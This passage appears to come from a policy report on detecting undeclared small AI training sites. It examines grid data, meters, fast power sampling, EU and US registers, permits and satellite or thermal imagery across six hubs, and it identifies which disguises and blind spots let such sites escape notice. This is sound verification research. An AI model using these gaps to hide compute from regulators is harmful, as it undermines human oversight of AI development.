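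The electricity company would also have a practical reason to care about 5 MW on such a feeder, since it can be a large part of the feeder's capacity. The same load would be less unusual at a substation in a hub. According to *AI needs so much power it's making yours worse*, a Dominion spokesman told Bloomberg that most new data centers in Virginia need their own substation and transformer. Dominion could see a 5 MW step at one of these substations within a day or so, but it would look like a data center gradually filling up with computers, which is what Dominion built the substation for.

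Dominion also has grid sensors that take many readings a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that engineers who studied some apparent power swings after an outage traced them to computing work that was cycling between high and low power about 0.4 times a second. A rhythm in the computing can therefore be visible on the grid. A site's reaction to a disturbance would be less useful for identifying the site, because its reactions can be inconsistent. The same review describes a Dominion site that dropped about 20 percent of its load during one voltage dip and all of its load during a shallower one.

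Ting Labs, formerly Whisker Labs, monitors the quality of the electricity supply with sensors in homes. On the day of the July event, its 1.4 million sensors traced the disturbance to Northern Virginia, as McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*. Anyone with access to such a network can locate the sudden loss of thousands of megawatts without the electricity company's help.

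Bloomberg used the company's readings to look for harmonics, which are distortions in the smooth wave of an alternating current. More than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of large data-center activity, according to DatacenterDynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid*. In the average US county, about 1.7 percent of sensors had at least one monthly reading above the threshold for bad harmonics. CleanTechnica reports that the share in Loudoun County was four times as high.

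The electricity companies disputed the findings. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, said home sensors do not directly measure grid harmonics and its own data contradicted the findings, but it declined to share that data with Bloomberg. Whisker Labs later found distorted power in 40 percent of homes in one area ComEd serves. ComEd replied that Whisker Labs' measures were not standard in the industry, according to Energy Central's *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste, company says*. Dominion said separate substations isolate data centers from nearby circuits and so limit their effect on other customers.

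Even if Bloomberg's analysis is right, a 50-mile radius covers a whole hub, and a correlation between distance and distortion does not prove that data centers are the cause. Home sensors would be very unlikely to single out one 5 MW building in Loudoun County, where distorted readings are already common. They might work better on a rural feeder that served both the site and its neighbors.

### The customer's meter

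A 5 MW site with its own account would appear on its meter as a separate 5 MW load. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data-center practice, writes that the company has collected detailed metering data on data-center customers since 2013. Their coincident peak, or combined draw at the hour of the system's highest demand, was 4 GW in 2025. The 5,563 MW peak for the whole zone is higher, probably because cooperatives such as NOVEC also supply data centers there. No single electricity company meters the entire hub.

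Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, breaks Dominion's share down further. Seven of the company's 54 data-center customers accounted for 72 percent of demand, and the other 47 accounted for the remaining 28 percent. Dominion expected to bill for 4.2 GW of demand in 2025, so those 47 customers averaged about 25 MW each. A new customer with a 5 MW site would be a fifth of that size.

However, one customer may have many buildings. Blackwell testified that Virginia had 451 data centers in 2024, using 3,583 MW in total (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). They averaged about 8 MW each, so a 5 MW building would not be unusual.

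The pattern of consumption would not stand out either. Blackwell puts the industry's load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, at about 90 percent. A training run that draws nearly 5 MW day and night would look much the same. How fast the load grew might be more revealing. Blackwell says that cloud companies tend to take three to five years to build up their load, colocation companies five to seven, and cryptocurrency miners about one. A site that went from nothing to 5 MW in a few weeks would be unusual, though Dominion might well suspect cryptocurrency mining first.

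A new customer that wants its own connection must also deal with Dominion long before its meter starts running. Under Dominion's standard process for data centers, the customer needs control of a site, an engineered plan and a $250,000 deposit before the company will begin a detailed study, which usually takes 9 to 12 months. The customer must then agree to reimburse Dominion for its investments if the customer cancels the project before the site receives power, and must sign an electric service agreement before Dominion installs a meter. Through this process, Dominion learns a good deal about the customer's land, finances and equipment, but not what its computers will do.

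Most of Dominion's attention goes to much bigger projects. JoJack reports that the company receives about ten requests a month for large connections, typically totaling 2,000 to 3,000 MW, which makes the average request at least 40 times the size of a 5 MW site. New federal rules are unlikely to change this. Wharton describes draft rules from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, that would require only data centers of 50 MW or more to register.

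An existing customer may not need a new connection to draw another 5 MW. As of July 2025, Dominion's electric service agreements covered 9.8 GW, more than twice the demand it expected to bill that year, so many customers could add that much within their existing contracts. Dominion would see the increase on the meter, but it would already have agreed to supply it.

The meter is less useful in a colocation building, where the landlord normally holds the account. If the building draws 50 MW, a 5 MW tenant accounts for a tenth of the reading. Dominion cannot tell from that reading whether an increase came from one tenant starting to train a model or ten tenants switching on ordinary servers. The landlord often can, since many landlords measure each tenant's power to bill for it. A regulator that wants to know about tenants will usually learn more from landlords than from the electricity company.

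The public can't see any of this. In its published data on large loads, PJM withholds even a zone's total if one customer accounts for all of it.

### Reading the meter twice a second

Ordinary billing meters also record too slowly to tell training from other kinds of computing. During training, the chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. A billing meter typically records one value every 15 to 60 minutes, so each value is an average over at least several hundred cycles.

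*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, which an inspector could clamp onto a building's supply cable. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases where the building was running finished models instead. Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested had much success, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used it. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing for the same result.

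This is the most promising use of power data for finding small sites, but so far it has been tested only on simulated data centers. The method detects a regular cycle in power use, so it also flags other work with a similar cycle. In the simulations, one training run accounted for 90 percent of the AI computers' peak power. That is a fair model of a 5 MW building devoted to a single run, but a poor one of a 5 MW tenant in a 50 MW colocation building, where the inspector would need to meter the tenant's own supply.

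False alarms would probably be manageable. The full-day test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so a regulator monitoring all 451 Virginia data centers could expect roughly one false alarm every two days. Lawful training would set off many more alarms, and the regulator would have to compare each one with what developers had declared. It would also need legal authority to install the meters.

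### Metered consumption in the other hubs

*Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) gives statewide projections for Texas and Arizona, not meter readings for Dallas and Phoenix. Data centers may take 16 percent of grid load in Texas and 17 percent in Arizona by 2030, compared with 25 percent in Northern Virginia in 2023. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has analyzed 32 events since January 2023 in which at least 100 MW of load, equal to the load of 20 small sites, reacted to a disturbance. Cryptocurrency mining was involved in 28 of them, and none has involved a traditional data center, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

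Solving the detection formula for σ gives a test for any hub, including Frankfurt and Singapore. With 39 days of data on each side, a 5 MW step would stand out by three standard errors only if σ were below about 36 MW and growth were negligible or very well understood. A single substation could easily meet that standard, but the total load of a large metropolitan area probably could not.

Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*, which is based on meter readings, puts their consumption at 5,100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2024. The country has about 200 data centers, most of them around Amsterdam, and the 45 or so that use more than 10 GWh a year account for around 90 percent of that electricity. A site that drew 5 MW all year would use 44 GWh, which is less than 1 percent of the national total but enough to put it in this group. A regulator with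 the individual readings could reasonably check every data center in the group, which would be much harder with Virginia's 451.

A single 39-day run would use only 4.7 GWh. If the site did little else that year, it would fall among the roughly 155 smaller data centers, which average about 2.4 GWh each. The figures cover only connections where the data center is the main activity, so they leave out the computer rooms of universities and hospitals. They would probably also leave out a training cluster that shared a connection with a factory.

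Statistics Netherlands compiled its earlier figures from network operators' data, as Statistics Netherlands' *Electricity supplied to data centres, 2017-2019* explains, so the operators evidently hold more detailed records than the agency publishes. Fieke Jansen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says that the operators TenneT and Liander could share such information if the government asked for it, but that the political will is lacking, according to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*

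## What registers, surveys and permits show

The Dutch government has a source of information besides network operators, because EU law now requires companies to file a yearly return on each data center they run. The United States has no equivalent yet, although a federal survey may start in 2027. Singapore decides in advance who may build a data center, and in every hub a new building normally needs permits. A newly built 5 MW site should therefore leave an official record in any of the six hubs. That record would cover the building and its power supply, but it would rarely include AI chips and would not include a training run.

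Whether a rule covers a 5 MW site depends largely on the rule's purpose. Rules for measuring energy use have thresholds of 0.3 to 1 MW of computing equipment, so they cover such a site, while the thresholds in rules for protecting the grid are 25 to 75 MW.

### European returns from 500 kilowatts

The European reporting duty comes from Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The duty applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, counted at the equipment's nominal rating. The 5 MW site in the worked example has about 3,570 kW, about seven times the threshold. Even a 1 MW site would have to report, because at a PUE of 1.4 it has about 714 kW of IT power. The regulation also covers how to report computer rooms in buildings with another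 main purpose, such as office blocks. Dutch electricity statistics leave these rooms out.

Each return lists the data center's owner, operator, municipality, type and opening month. The operator also reports installed IT power, floor area, electricity and water use, waste heat, renewable energy, server capacity and data traffic volume. Of these, server capacity comes closest to measuring computing power. Operators do not have to list their chips or describe what the chips compute.

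In a colocation building, the landlord files one return for the whole building. If the landlord needs figures from tenants, the regulation allows the landlord to collect them through an anonymous internal system. Officials who read the return would learn how much power the building's servers need, but not which tenant has the most powerful servers.

Officials could still learn something from a site's power per square meter. In the first reporting round, German data centers averaged 2,931 kW of IT power and 2,652 square meters of computer room, or about 1.1 kW per square meter. The worked example has 24 racks. If each rack and its share of the aisles took up 5 square meters, the room would cover 120 square meters and draw about 30 kW per square meter, 27 times the German average. An official who sorted the returns by density would find this site near the top of the list. Sites that run finished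 AI models or scientific simulations would rank there too, so density could only suggest where to ask further questions. It would also be of little use in a large colocation building. If the site were one tenant in an otherwise typical 50 MW building, the building's average would rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 kW per square meter.

The returns also arrive late, because operators report by May 15 on the previous calendar year. A 39-day run that began on January 1, 2026 would have ended on February 9, and the first return covering it would be due 15 months later. If equipment changed during the year, operators report a weighted average of installed power, so a data center that added 3,570 kW of chips at the start of October would show an increase of only about 900 kW in that year's return.

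Each member state can read every return from its own territory, and the Commission can read all returns. Both must keep the details of individual centers confidential, and the public database contains only national and EU totals. The directive also requires operators to publish some facts about their centers, but they may withhold trade secrets. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. A foreign verifier who suspected a government of running a secret training site would get little help from the register, because that government administers it and may lawfully omit military sites.

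Germany set a lower threshold of 300 kW in its Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023. A 5 MW site is far above both thresholds, but the lower one means German officials also receive returns from many smaller centers. The Netherlands has published individual returns, and the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) calls its publication more transparent than that of any other member state. Neighbors and journalists around Amsterdam can therefore check some entries against buildings they know, while only officials can check individual entries for Frankfurt in the EU database.

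### How much of Europe is in the register

A site's absence from the register would be suspicious only if most other data centers were in it, and in the first round most were not. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, compares the number of returns with the estimated number of data centers in each country. The table gives these figures for the EU as a whole and six of the larger markets, along with the number of returns in the size class that would include a 5 MW site.

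| Country | Estimated data centers | Returns | Share | Returns with 2–10 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 75 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 56 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 18 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 17 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 10 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 8 |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 217 |

Six member states had no returns. Even Germany, which did best among these markets, had an estimated 121 more data centers than returns, and the Netherlands had an estimated 107 more.

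These shares are not compliance rates, because the estimated totals come largely from Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which operators list themselves voluntarily, and some of the centers in it may be too small to have to report. Some of the centers that did report were also below 500 kW. Another directory, which the same assessment uses as an example, lists 529 data centers in Germany, which would reduce the German share to 63 percent. The assessment found that no member state could supply full information on how many data centers it had. Without a complete list, officials cannot tell whether an operator that hasn't reported was required to.

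Much of the gap has ordinary causes. The scheme was new, and many operators filed late or had trouble uploading their data. Colocation landlords often couldn't get information about their tenants' servers or were barred by contract from sharing it. Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. So a missing return is weak evidence that anyone is hiding anything.

The returns that did arrive were often incomplete. Of the 85 from the Netherlands, 31 do not appear in any of the assessment's size classes, apparently because the operators left out installed power, the figure a verifier would most want.

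Some of the numbers also look wrong. Across the EU, the average installed IT power was 17,075 kW, but average IT electricity use corresponds to a steady draw of only 1,764 kW. If both figures were right, European data centers would be using about 10 percent of their installed IT power. The same calculation gives 41 percent for Germany. A few data-entry errors could explain the difference. If three 3 MW centers had entered their power in watts instead of kilowatts, the EU average would rise by more than 12,000 kW. The assessment warns of outliers and possible confusion over units.

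Later rounds do not seem to have solved these problems. Uptime Institute reports that the data for 2024 renewed concerns about quality and that disputes over confidentiality compromised the reporting round. It also reports that the Dutch data, which were published openly, exposed persistent errors. This is a good argument for publishing individual returns, because outsiders need to see the entries to correct them.

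The 2026 release reportedly covered 776 data centers with 6.4 GW of capacity, although the European Commission's page on the database gives neither figure. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* puts the EU's total capacity at 12 GW in 2025. On these numbers, the register contains about 35 percent of the EU's data centers but 53 percent of capacity, so the missing centers would average about 4 MW each, compared with about 8 MW for those that reported. This comparison is rough, because the figures cover different years and may mix IT power with facility power, but it suggests that the register is least complete for data centers about the size of a small training site.

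The Commission also plans to use the database to rate data centers. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* describes a draft regulation of July 2026 that would give them a mandatory sustainability rating and an electronic label. Operators might report their data more carefully if customers could see the ratings. But the ratings would cover energy and water use, so a center that trained an undeclared model could still score well if it used both efficiently.

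### An American survey that may start in 2027

The United States has no comparable register, and national estimates rely on models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts with data on shipments of computer equipment and then estimates how much electricity each device and its cooling will use. Because this approach follows sales, it can count chips that went to an unknown building, but it cannot show where the building is.

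The federal government has begun to collect data from operators directly. On March 25, 2026, the Energy Information Administration announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the region around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies that operate data centers there and planned to ask each about at least one of them, so a company with 20 buildings could take part by describing one. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, the site, its servers and its cooling. The pilots included the Northern Virginia and Dallas hubs but not Phoenix.

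In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April, EIA (2026) said it would run a second set of pilots in at least three more states, finish both sets by September 30, and then develop a mandatory national survey. The pilots' definition of a data center includes any part of a building that mainly houses computers and their supporting equipment. A national survey with the same definition would cover a training cluster in one corner of a warehouse.

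On November 27, the agency then proposed an annual survey called Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, and the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. At a PUE of 1.4, that threshold corresponds to 1.4 MW of total facility power, so a 5 MW site would be well above it and only the smallest training sites would fall below it.

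As of early December 2026, the survey is only a proposal. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form still needs federal approval. The agency intends to run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026. Voltgrid News notes that the proposal doesn't list the questions or say whether companies must answer, even though the April letter promised a mandatory survey.

A mandatory survey would still be a poor way to detect undeclared training. Under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality, EIA would publish only aggregate results and could use the answers only for statistics, so a regulator could not simply ask for the forms. The survey would improve knowledge of declared sites, which would help explain ordinary loads, but EIA could not send a questionnaire to the operator of a data center it didn't know about.

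EIA could find some of these operators by looking for customers that utilities report as data centers but that have not answered the operators' survey. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), describes a bill, passed by Congress on December 1, that would have the agency add computing sites to Form EIA-861, its existing questionnaire for electricity companies. If that report is right and the utilities list individual sites, EIA could make this comparison, but only for customers that the utilities know are data centers.

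Another bill would make more of this information public. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) describes the Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in late October. The act would require operators to disclose who owns their data centers and how much energy and water the centers use, and EIA would publish the information. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading answers could be fined up to $1 million a day. The ownership data would be most useful to outside researchers, although a data center's owner may have no connection with the training done there.

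### Grid rules that start above 5 megawatts

State and regional rules on large electricity users are stricter than the federal survey, but a 5 MW site is too small for them to apply. The rules are meant to determine whether the grid can serve a new customer and what will happen if that customer suddenly disconnects. Sudden disconnection is a serious concern when thousands of megawatts are involved, as the July 2026 outage in Northern Virginia showed, but it hardly matters for 5 MW.

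PJM proposed a registry of large electricity users in July 2026. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reports that the plan covered 13 states and that large users could have their power cut during shortages. According to 商傳媒, federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to the registry. That threshold is ten times the size of the worked example. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved a separate class for Dominion Energy customers of 25 MW or more, with long contracts and minimum payments.

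The main Texas law is Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. It sets standards for connecting customers that demand at least 75 MW at one site, though the state's utility commission may choose a lower threshold. These customers must provide information about their backup generators and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. The second requirement keeps planners from counting the same project twice. Both disclosures would help someone trying to follow a company's plans, but a 5 MW site in Dallas is well below the 75 MW threshold and would not have to make either.

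Several small sites could together exceed these limits. Fifteen 5 MW sites would total 75 MW, but a grid official enforcing Senate Bill 6 would have no reason to count them as one large customer merely because they worked on the same training run. The rules apply to connections to the grid, whereas AI laws apply to the total computing used for a model.

### Permits for buildings and generators

In the American hubs, the most useful public records today are local. In March 2025, Loudoun County ended automatic approval for data centers in the areas where it still applied, so new projects now need the county board's consent after a public hearing. The city of Phoenix changed its zoning rules in July 2025 to require a special permit for data centers. Other cities in the Phoenix hub, such as Mesa and Chandler, have their own rules. These procedures give neighbors and journalists an address, a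 site plan and an applicant's name before construction begins.

Texas requires owners to register most commercial construction projects that cost $50,000 or more with its Department of Licensing and Regulation, which checks that disabled people will be able to use the building. The public can search the entries, which typically give an address, a cost, a floor area and a short description. A 5 MW data center would cost far more than $50,000 to build or fit out. The register is therefore a better way to find small sites in Dallas than the large-load law, at least if the owner describes the project accurately. Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, so outside city limits there may be no planning decision to consult.

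The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) explains that EU law does not itself require environmental impact assessments for data centers, although member states often do. National and local rules therefore determine whether a small site near Frankfurt or Amsterdam needs one, and an existing industrial building may need much less paperwork than a new one.

Air permits for backup generators provide another record. Most data centers keep diesel generators to run on during a power cut. Diesel exhaust pollutes the air, so an application to an environmental agency for an air permit normally lists the number and size of the engines, how long they may run, the site's address and the name of the company responsible.

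Virginia exempts emergency diesel generators from its permit for new sources only if their combined electrical output at a site is below 1,125 kW. A 5 MW facility with enough generators to supply its full load would exceed that limit more than fourfold. Maricopa County handles air permits in Phoenix. Texas authorizes many emergency engines through a general rule, so a small site in Dallas may never file an individual application. In the EU, a 2015 directive requires member states to keep public registers of combustion plants with a heat input of 1 to 50 MW, including backup generators. If a diesel engine turns 40 percent of its fuel energy into electricity, a generator of about 400 kW would reach the lower limit. Such a register could reveal a new data center near Frankfurt even though its energy return is confidential.

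Generator permits also help estimate a building's power capacity, and Epoch AI uses them this way for its database. The estimate is usually an upper limit because owners install spare generators and leave room for growth. Three 2.5 MW generators might support a 5 MW facility with one in reserve, or a 7.5 MW facility with none.

The method works less well for training than for most other computing. A bank or a hospital cannot go without its servers for an hour, but a training run can resume from its last saved copy after an outage, so the operator may decide that full backup is not worth the money. Even if the operator installs generators, a permit for 5 MW of diesel engines does not show whether they serve a data center, a factory or a large hospital. A tenant in a colocation building uses the landlord's generators, and the landlord probably got the permit years earlier.

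Building permits share that last problem. Officials examine a site when somebody builds it, enlarges it or changes its equipment. Converting old server rooms for AI may therefore leave a record, but a tenant that switches its existing AI chips to training has nothing to file.

### Singapore's allocation by application

Singapore controls new capacity more tightly than the other five hubs. Companies that want to build a data center apply in occasional rounds run by two government agencies, the Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The agencies compare the proposals on criteria that include energy efficiency and value to the economy, and give the winners a fixed amount of capacity. The first round awarded about 80 MW to four operators in 2023. The second opened on December 1, 2025, and the agencies have since provisionally allocated 200 MW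 to four operators.

The average award was therefore 20 MW in the first round and 50 MW in the second. A 5 MW site would be a quarter of the first average and a tenth of the second. With so few winners, officials can know each project in detail. They see the plans before construction and can attach conditions to the capacity. None of the other hubs has a national authority that chooses individual data centers in this way.

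An unapproved new data center in Singapore would therefore be suspicious whatever it computed. An official would not have to prove that it was training a model, because the operator would first have to explain why it was running without an allocation. To find such a site, the official could list the customers that use several megawatts, remove the approved data centers and known factories, and investigate the rest. This would still take work, because 5 MW is not an unusual load for a factory, and a cluster inside one might pass as industrial equipment until somebody visited. But an official who found rows of servers there would have good grounds to act.

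A change of use inside an approved data center is much harder to notice. Officials expect servers there, and the approved use would explain the load. Switching to training would not change the allocated capacity, so the authorities would need information about the tenant's chips, or fast power measurements, to detect it.

Most of Singapore's capacity is also older than this system. The two rounds total 280 MW, of which the second round's 200 MW is still provisional. Even if all 80 MW from the first round were running, it would be less than a tenth of either CBRE's or Knight Frank's total for the city. A training cluster in Singapore is therefore much more likely to be in a building that never went through an allocation round.

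### The records for each hub

The table lists the most relevant records for a new 5 MW site. For a tenant in an existing data center, most of these records would cover only the landlord's building.

| Hub | Record | Threshold | Who can read individual entries | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Annual energy return | 300 kW under Germany's 2023 act; 500 kW of IT power under EU rules | German authorities and the Commission | Tenants, chip types, defense sites |
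| Amsterdam | Annual energy return | 500 kW of IT power | Dutch authorities and the Commission; the public, where the Netherlands has published returns | Tenants, chip types, defense sites; installed power in many returns |
| Northern Virginia | County approval and state air permit | New data center in Loudoun County; 1,125 kW of emergency diesel generators | The public | Tenants, chips, later changes of use |
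| Dallas | State construction registration | $50,000 project cost | The public | Power use, tenants, work on chips or software |
| Phoenix | City special permit and county air permit | New data center within the city; generators that need a permit | The public | Tenants, chips, later changes of use |
| Singapore | Capacity allocation | New data-center capacity | Government agencies; the public sees the awards | Older data centers, tenants, changes of use |
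| All three US hubs, from 2027 if approved | Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT power | EIA, for statistics only | Operators EIA does not know about |

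## What satellite and thermal images show

A foreign verifier may never see those records, but it can buy satellite images of any of the six hubs without permission. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Singapore covers about 735 square kilometers, so one full set would cost at least $11,000. Any government could afford that, but recognizing a 5 MW site in the images is much harder.

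### Cooling, generators and a substation

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units topped with fans, either on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators are long boxes in a row along a wall. In the United States, the substation is typically a gray slab covered with electrical equipment. Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less to identify these features, and pixels smaller than 30 centimeters to see the small fans on some cooling units.

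All three features shrink as power demand falls. One Google data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and their combined capacity is 210.5 MW according to Epoch AI's model. That is about 15 MW per fan, three times what a 5 MW site needs. A small site is more likely to use air-cooled chillers the size of a shipping container. A large chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, so a 5 MW site would need around five.

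The site might have two or three large generators, as a hospital might, or none if its operator accepts that a power cut will interrupt training. It may not need a new substation either. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis drew its first 8 MW from an existing substation next door, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a hub, an analyst could also overestimate a building's power use from a substation beside it, because that substation may serve only the neighbors.

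A building for a few megawatts of AI training would be small. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates will have 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters. That is 5,000 square meters per hall, including its share of the grounds, which is less than a soccer field. The Federation warns in its report that smaller data centers can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and show none of the usual features.

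Satellite images are most useful during construction. In April 2025, the developer of the Ajman site announced that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. But an operator that installs 24 racks in an existing warehouse doesn't clear land or pour foundations, so the only visible change might be a few new chillers.

### How Epoch AI finds data centers

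Epoch AI usually learns of data centers from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media posts and its own earlier research, and then looks at images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they knew in Indiana. The Federation's report concludes that images are poorly suited to finding even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic.

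Researchers sometimes find a site by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's team came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. A hub gets more of this incidental attention than an isolated plot, although the sites the team noticed in New Albany were large.

Epoch AI's database now covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 15 percent in November 2025. Much of the rest is missing because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and is still expanding outside the United States, not because the sites are hidden. It also misses many smaller sites. The coverage figure is uncertain, with low and high estimates of 30 and 79 percent. Applied to the 20.2 million leading AI chips in one of Epoch AI's counts, that gap is almost 10 million chips, enough to fill nearly 5,800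 small sites like the one in the worked example.

Estimates for individual buildings are also too rough to reveal a small tenant. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and they ranged from 139 to 190 MW. That 51 MW range is about ten times the load of a 5 MW tenant, even though the site is one of the best-documented data centers in the world. When Epoch AI works from cooling equipment alone, it expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power about 80 percent of the time. A 5 MW tenant moving into a 45 MW building would change the total by 11 percent, well inside that margin, and might not require any new cooling equipment.

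Some large buildings have no obvious fans outside, which are the most useful feature to look for. Amazon's standard data center is one example, and it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. For now, an analyst cannot rule out a building just because no fans are visible on its roof.

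### A classifier that missed four small sites

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that classifies buildings as data centers or not, provides the best evidence on how small a site an image search can find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the program identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a small university cluster.

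Four cases are too few to show much. Even if the classifier could find half of all data centers below 10 MW, it would miss all four one time in 16. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result rules out only detection rates above about 53 percent.

The evidence on sites of 1 to 10 MW is weaker still, because two of the four missed sites were smaller than 1 MW. A classifier that found three-quarters of sites in the 1 to 10 MW range would still miss both of the other two one time in 16. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the range that includes the 5 MW site. The results are compatible with a detection limit at 4 MW, a limit at 9 MW, or a gradual decline in detection as sites get smaller.

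The perfect score above 10 MW needs similar caution because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the classifier examined. If there were only ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent. They also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole city.

### Four sizes of site

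Koopmanschap and Barten also ask what cooling equipment a site of a given size would need and how common that equipment is. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, close to the 1.16 kilowatts in the worked example (4,320 H100-equivalents in 5 MW). Their figures for ordinary buildings come from a 2018 US federal survey of commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Likely cooling equipment | Ordinary US commercial buildings with such equipment |
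|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of towers or chillers | Few comparable buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | Packaged air conditioners on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

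They argue that a 10 MW site would look odd because it would have a row of cooling towers beside a small building. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are mostly found on much larger buildings. At 1 MW, the site would have air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, nothing outside would distinguish it from an ordinary business.

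The 5 MW site falls between the second and third rows. Cooling towers become economical somewhere between 5 and 10 MW, so the site could have either towers or chillers, and an analyst who searched only for towers might miss it.

The survey figures support a sharp break between 10 MW and 1 MW less well than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling towers as anomalous on smaller buildings because only 3 percent have them, but they call a chiller plant on a small or mid-size building unremarkable even though only 3 percent of all buildings have central chillers. The buildings with central chillers contain 19 percent of floor space, so they must be much larger than average, and probably fewer than 3 percent of small buildings have them. Five large chillers around a 1,000-square-meter warehouse might therefore attract a careful analyst's attention. The figures also cover American commercial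 buildings in general. They may not hold in tropical Singapore, and they are the wrong baseline for a street in Loudoun County where every other building is a data center.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single open study, by Clymer. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. If an operator is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier could confidently rule out the existence of even one site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser consider underground sites and sites disguised as industry on land more likely than sites on the seabed (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk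 to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026), which is another reason to worry about ordinary-looking buildings.

Aircraft and drones can capture details of a few centimeters and photograph a building from the side, but their images do not show what is in the racks. In April 2025, images from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. Neighbors and domestic regulators can use this method, but a foreign verifier needs access to the airspace.

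### The heat from 5 megawatts

A data center turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so a 5 MW site gives off about 5 MW of heat day and night. Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation from surfaces, so one might expect them to show a hot roof.

Very little of the heat leaves through the roof, however. A typical insulated roof might let through 0.3 watts per square meter for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. If the computer room is 20°C warmer than the night air, that is 6 watts per square meter, which would warm the roof's outer surface by about 0.3°C. A 2,000-square-meter roof would lose 12 kilowatts in total, or 0.24 percent of the site's heat. The loss depends on the indoor temperature and the insulation, so the roof of a 50 MW hall of the same size and indoor temperature would be about as warm, and so would the roof of a well-heated office.

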